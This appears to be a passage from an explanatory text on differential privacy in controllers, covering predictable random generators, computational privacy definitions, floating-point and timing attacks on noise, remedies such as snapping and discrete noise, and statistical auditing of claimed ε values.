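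Some random number generators can be predicted from their past outputs. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, long the default generator in Python, can work out its entire internal state. The US Census Bureau used it in the first prototype of the system that protects the 2020 census. Most of the counts in that system's detailed tables are truly zero, so a published noisy count is often just the noise. Garfinkel and Leclerc, who worked at the Bureau, sketch an attack that needs a run of 313 such counts, provided the attacker can work backwards from each noise value to the generator's output. Similarly, a neighbour who knows that a family is on holiday can read the outcome of a random toss from each setting of the empty house's heater.

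Careless handling of seeds can make even a good random number generator insecure. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends that reviewers check that the generator is cryptographically secure, that the seed is not written into the code or saved, and that generators running in parallel have different seeds. If two sensors in a house share a seed, for instance, they add the same noise, and subtracting one reading from the other gives the exact difference between the rooms. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, explains that developers use fixed seeds to reproduce their results when testing and debugging, but a fixed seed may then stay in the released product.

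### The cost of true random bits

The census is an extreme case. Garfinkel and Leclerc estimate that it needs about 90 terabytes of random data. One hardware device they mention produces 350 megabits of true randomness per second and would need about 24 days. A single Intel processor could deliver the data in 31 hours through its built-in random number instruction, but that output is itself pseudorandom, computed by a generator that a hardware source reseeds frequently. The bureau settled on a software generator based on the cipher AES-256, seeded partly from the hardware. Its planners assumed an attacker who has unlimited computing power but cannot break AES-256. Taken literally, these assumptions contradict each other, since an attacker with unlimited computing power can try every key.

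Controllers need far fewer random bits than the 350-megabit device produces. The heater needs two fair random bits per hour to match occupancy with probability exactly 0.75, and the device produces a year's supply, 17,520 bits, in 50 microseconds. A balancing robot that adds a 64-bit noise value to each of 100 readings per second uses less than one part in 50,000 of the device's output. True random sources are therefore fast enough for most controllers to use instead of pseudorandom noise.

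Trusting a hardware random source is the harder problem, because nobody can inspect a generator sealed inside a chip, and such sources do fail. Linux developers began checking their output in 2019, after finding that some AMD machines stopped producing random values after waking from sleep. A physical source may also be slightly biased, and then the exact ε in a proof no longer holds. *Applications of Certified Randomness* proposes using random bits whose unpredictability a user can verify, which would give what it calls everlasting privacy.

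### Assuming a bounded eavesdropper

Cryptographers have a definition for the weaker guarantee that pseudorandom noise provides. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy*, proposed several versions in 2009. In the form given by *SoK* (2026), a survey of private machine learning, a mechanism M satisfies the definition if, for every two adjacent inputs x and x′ and every feasible test T,

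P(T(M(x)) = 1) ≤ e^ε · P(T(M(x′)) = 1) + δ + negl(κ)

Here κ is a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and a test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than a power of κ. The term negl(κ) shrinks faster than one over any power of κ. It accounts for unlikely events such as guessing the key.

Pseudorandom noise from a secure generator meets this definition whenever true noise would meet the ordinary one. If a feasible test broke the inequality only with pseudorandom noise, it could distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which no feasible test can do when the generator is secure.

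Without the two added terms, the definition would be no weaker than ordinary differential privacy. Mironov and colleagues prove this using the test "is the output exactly r?", which any computer can run. If the inequality holds for this test with nothing added, the probabilities of each output are within a factor of e^ε of each other. Summing these probabilities gives the same limit for every set of outputs, and therefore for an unbounded eavesdropper.

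Designers accept the weaker guarantee because it can allow much more accurate results when two parties each hold private data. Suppose two households that don't trust each other want to compare their occupancy over a year of 8,760 hours by subtracting the number of hours in which they differ from the number in which they match. One household can reverse each of its entries with probability 25% before sending its record. The other can use that record to compute an estimate, then add a little noise before announcing the result. With ε = ln 3 for each entry, the typical error is about 162. A trusted third party with both records could give the same protection with a typical error of about 2.6.

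When two parties compute the inner product of their private records with differential privacy, the result contains some error. Earlier work proved that against unbounded adversaries this error must grow in proportion to √n, where n is the length of the records. Against bounded adversaries the error can stay constant, because the parties can imitate a trusted third party using oblivious transfer, a cryptographic protocol in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one of them without revealing which. *Mildly Accurate Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) proves that any protocol whose error stays below roughly n^(1/6) can be used to build oblivious transfer, so this tool is unavoidable at that accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore depends completely on a hardness assumption. For errors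 between n^(1/6) and √n, the weakest sufficient assumption is still unknown.

A single controller that releases one simple action gains nothing from assuming that the eavesdropper has limited computing power. For the on/off heater, a test of one setting can only check whether the heater is on, which any computer can do. Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, report that earlier work, *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy*, had shown the same for many tasks with low-dimensional outputs. Those results don't settle whether the same is true of a long sequence of actions.

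Ghazi and colleagues constructed the first task that a single data holder can perform under the computational definition but not under the ordinary one. The data holder releases a program that answers 1 on the true data set and 0 on any data set that belongs to a special collection and is very different from the true one. The program is scrambled so that nobody can feasibly read the data from its code, and no feasible search finds more than a few members of the collection. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation can run the program on every member until it answers 1, and so find a data set close to the true one. Ghazi and colleagues designed the task to separate the two definitions, and their proof uses strong cryptographic assumptions. They hope that natural tasks will show a similar gain, but nobody has proved this for a task in control.

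### When a hardness assumption weakens

A cryptographic scheme can weaken even if computers get no faster. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK's designers include researchers in Leiden and at the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

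HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Using it halves the effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps per second, recovering a key would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and the attack doesn't affect other lattice-based schemes.

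No noise generator uses HAWK, so the attack doesn't expose any private data, but it does show how quickly an estimate of how hard a scheme is to break can change. The Census Bureau's generator depends on AES, which is still secure. Anthropic also reported an attack on AES that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones of its type, but it works only on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds and needs 2^105 chosen messages.

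Newly feasible attacks on cryptography would do more harm to privacy than to signatures. Engineers can replace a broken signature scheme before anyone forges a signature with it. But if a thermostat has published five years of readings hidden by pseudorandom noise, replacing its generator protects only future readings. Anyone who kept the old readings can remove the noise once an attack on the generator becomes feasible.

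### Rounding that reveals the input

Even truly random noise can fail to hide a value if the computer mishandles the numbers. If a count is either 100 or 101 and the noise added to it is large but always even, an even result proves that the count was 100. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, uses this example to introduce a flaw that he found in all four general-purpose systems for differentially private computation available at the time.

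Those systems draw Laplace noise by choosing a random number between 0 and 1, taking its logarithm and multiplying by the scale λ. Computers usually store such numbers in the double-precision format, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. The logarithms of the available numbers land on some values in this format several times and on others never. Adding the true answer shifts this irregular pattern, so a different set of results is possible for each input.

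Mironov gives an example with λ = 3 and a true answer of 0 or 1. The result 1.5 + 2 × 2^−52 can occur only if the answer is 1, and the next larger floating-point number, 1.5 + 3 × 2^−52, only if it is 0. Both differ from 1.5 by less than one part in a thousand trillion, but an eavesdropper who sees the last digits of either result can tell which answer is true.

Adding more noise doesn't fix the flaw. At λ = 1,000,000, a single result still rules out the wrong one of two answers that differ by 1 almost 40% of the time, although the noise should give ε = 0.000001 and leave an eavesdropper almost no better than chance. An eavesdropper who guesses in the remaining cases is right about 70% of the time, and ten results with fresh noise give certainty in more than 99% of cases. Mironov used the flaw to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the system calculated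 a total ε below 0.000001.

Rounding can also make the sensitivity wrong. Mironov describes a sum of about a billion numbers, the first very large and the others tiny and negative. Raising the first number by 1 should raise the sum by 1. In double-precision arithmetic, the sum rises by 129, because the larger first number is just big enough that each tiny subtraction rounds away. Noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1 would then be 129 times too small.

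### Later attacks and repairs

*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that the usual implementations of Gaussian noise, the kind control engineers mostly use, have a similar flaw. One common method generates two noise values at a time from the same pair of random numbers. For each possible input, the attacker subtracts it from the outputs to find the noise it would imply, then checks whether any pair of random numbers could have produced both values. The check sometimes accepts an impossible pair, so the attack makes mistakes, but it worked on implementations in the programming tools NumPy, PyTorch and Go. Against a machine-learning method that adds noise during training, it identified whether a batch of data contained a particular record, with a success rate of up to 92.56%. A controller that adds Gaussian noise to every reading publishes consecutive values, which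 this attack needs.

Some obvious repairs fail. Rounding the noise before adding it, for example to multiples of 2^−32, protects two inputs that differ by 1 but not two that differ by 2^−33. In the second case no result is possible under both inputs, so every release reveals which one was used. Ensuring that the noise can take every representable value also fails, because representable numbers are closer together near zero. If the true answer is 0, the sum can be a value near zero that is impossible when the true answer is 1.

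Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds after the addition:

1. Limit the true answer to a range from −B to B.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale λ, calculated with a logarithm that is always rounded correctly.
3. Round the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ.
4. Limit the result to the range from −B to B again.

The possible results are now the same for every input. Mironov proves that for an answer with sensitivity 1, the mechanism has ε = 1/λ + 2^−49 · B/λ, where the second term is negligible for any ordinary range. However, the rounding makes the results coarse. At λ = 3, the mechanism reports only multiples of 4, which adds an error of up to 2.

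Discrete noise also avoids the problem. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* replaces the normal distribution with a version that takes only whole-number values, which a computer can represent exactly. A thermostat could count temperature in tenths of a degree and add a random whole number of tenths.

*Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) reports new attacks on existing libraries and compares their defences. Google's libraries draw discrete noise and round to a fixed grid. IBM's library does not round, but combines random numbers so that the result is harder to work backwards from. That may stop a practical attacker, but it does not protect against one with unlimited computation. The paper's own method, interval refining, calculates the noisy result to increasing precision until it is certain how the exact result would round. The published number is therefore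 a rounded version of the ideal one, and rounding preserves the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing.

These problems affect controllers that send numerical readings or commands, but the on/off heater avoids them if it compares two random bits with a fixed rule and never handles a fraction.

### Time as an output

Discrete noise can instead leak through running time. Jin and colleagues examined software that draws this noise by simulating coin tosses until the first head. Larger noise needs more tosses, so it takes longer to draw. An attacker who has measured typical running times can time one release, estimate the size of the noise and subtract it. Against a sum protected by discrete Laplace noise, the attack succeeded up to 99.65% of the time. It affected one of Google's libraries and the code published with an earlier paper on discrete noise. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private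 Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) reviews timing and rounding as the side channels that threaten practical implementations.

The proof for discrete noise is still correct, but it bounds only what the value reveals, and the attacker also sees the timing. Timing can leak information even when the action reveals nothing. Suppose that whenever a motion sensor detects someone, a controller turns a heater on or off at random, with equal probability. Each setting is independent of occupancy. But the heater switches only when someone is moving about, so a neighbour who sees it switch knows that someone is home.

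Mason, Chiariotti and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Goal-Oriented Communication*, studied this kind of leak in remote control. A controller asks a distant sensor for the system's state only when it needs an update, and it uses each reported state to decide how long to wait before asking again. The eavesdropper sees only when messages pass, so even perfect encryption would not prevent the leak.

In simulations with 30 possible states, Mason and colleagues calculated the eavesdropper's exact posterior from the timing of messages, including later ones. When the controller chose its requests purely for efficiency, the eavesdropper guessed the state correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance.

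Making requests at fixed intervals removes the leak when the controller only estimates the state. Mason and colleagues prove that such a schedule eventually reveals nothing beyond the long-run frequency of each state. The fixed schedule is less efficient, and the unprotected one earned up to 50% more reward when requests were expensive. If the controller also steers the system, the eavesdropper still gets some information, because they know which state the controller is aiming for.

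Mason and colleagues also tested two compromises:

- The first calculates the leak as it goes and changes to fixed intervals when the leak passes a threshold. On a scale where 1 means that the eavesdropper knows the state exactly, it reduced the average leak in the estimation task from about 0.8 to 0.45. It earned about 10% more than fixed intervals alone.
- The second gives several states the same waiting time, so that an interval no longer identifies one state. In the control task it reduced the leak from 0.5 to below 0.2 and kept almost all of the reward.

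The first method decides whether to change schedules based on the state just reported, so that decision also carries information about the state. The published formulas for the eavesdropper's posterior apply to a schedule that never changes, so the figure of 0.45 may be too low.

The general remedy is to include everything the eavesdropper can observe in the proof, including timing. A designer can then make the controller act at fixed times and release each result after a fixed delay that is long enough for the slowest calculation. This slows the system somewhat, as when a traffic shaper sends data at set intervals.

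### Testing a claimed ε

An auditor can check a claimed ε without reading the proof. They run the system many times on each of two adjacent inputs, x and x′, choose a set S of outputs and count how often the output falls in S. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

ε ≥ ln [(P(S | x) − δ) / P(S | x′)]

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its heater has ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. An auditor runs the heater 1,000 times with someone home, and it comes on 750 times. In 1,000 runs with nobody home, it comes on 250 times. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least 0.723 with someone home and at most 0.277 with nobody home. The ratio of these bounds is 2.6, so ε is at least 0.96 and the claim is false.

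An audit of this kind can also find errors like the one in Hale and colleagues' algorithm, which confuses the noise's standard deviation with its variance. For the claimed ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, no test should tell two equally likely adjacent trajectories apart more than 53.0% of the time. The error makes the noise smaller, so the best test is right 54.1% of the time. An auditor would need about 16,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

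The number of runs also limits how large an ε an auditor can demonstrate. If the heater always matched occupancy, no finite ε would hold. But after 1,000 runs in each state, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 5.6, because an event that never happened in those runs may still have a probability of about 0.4%.

A system that passes an audit may still be unsafe, because the definition covers every set of outputs and every pair of adjacent inputs, and an auditor can try only a few. Sorting Mironov's noisy results into bins a tenth of a unit wide would produce nearly identical smooth curves for the two inputs. Noise rounded to multiples of 2^−32 passes a test on inputs that differ by 1 but fails completely on inputs that differ by half that spacing. If a sensor publishes its exact state once in a million readings, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of missing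 the leak.

If a controller's noise comes from a secure pseudorandom generator, no feasible test can tell it from true randomness, so the system would pass any practical audit over any realistic number of runs. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation can still remove the noise by trying every seed.

Reading the code can find faults that are hard to catch by experiment. Garfinkel and Leclerc examined a Python package that takes random numbers from Intel's hardware instruction. When the hardware has no random number ready, the instruction returns zero and clears a flag. The package did not check the flag, so on a busy computer it could have used zeros as noise. The fault would have appeared only when demand was high, so an audit on an idle machine would probably have missed it. The developer corrected it promptly.
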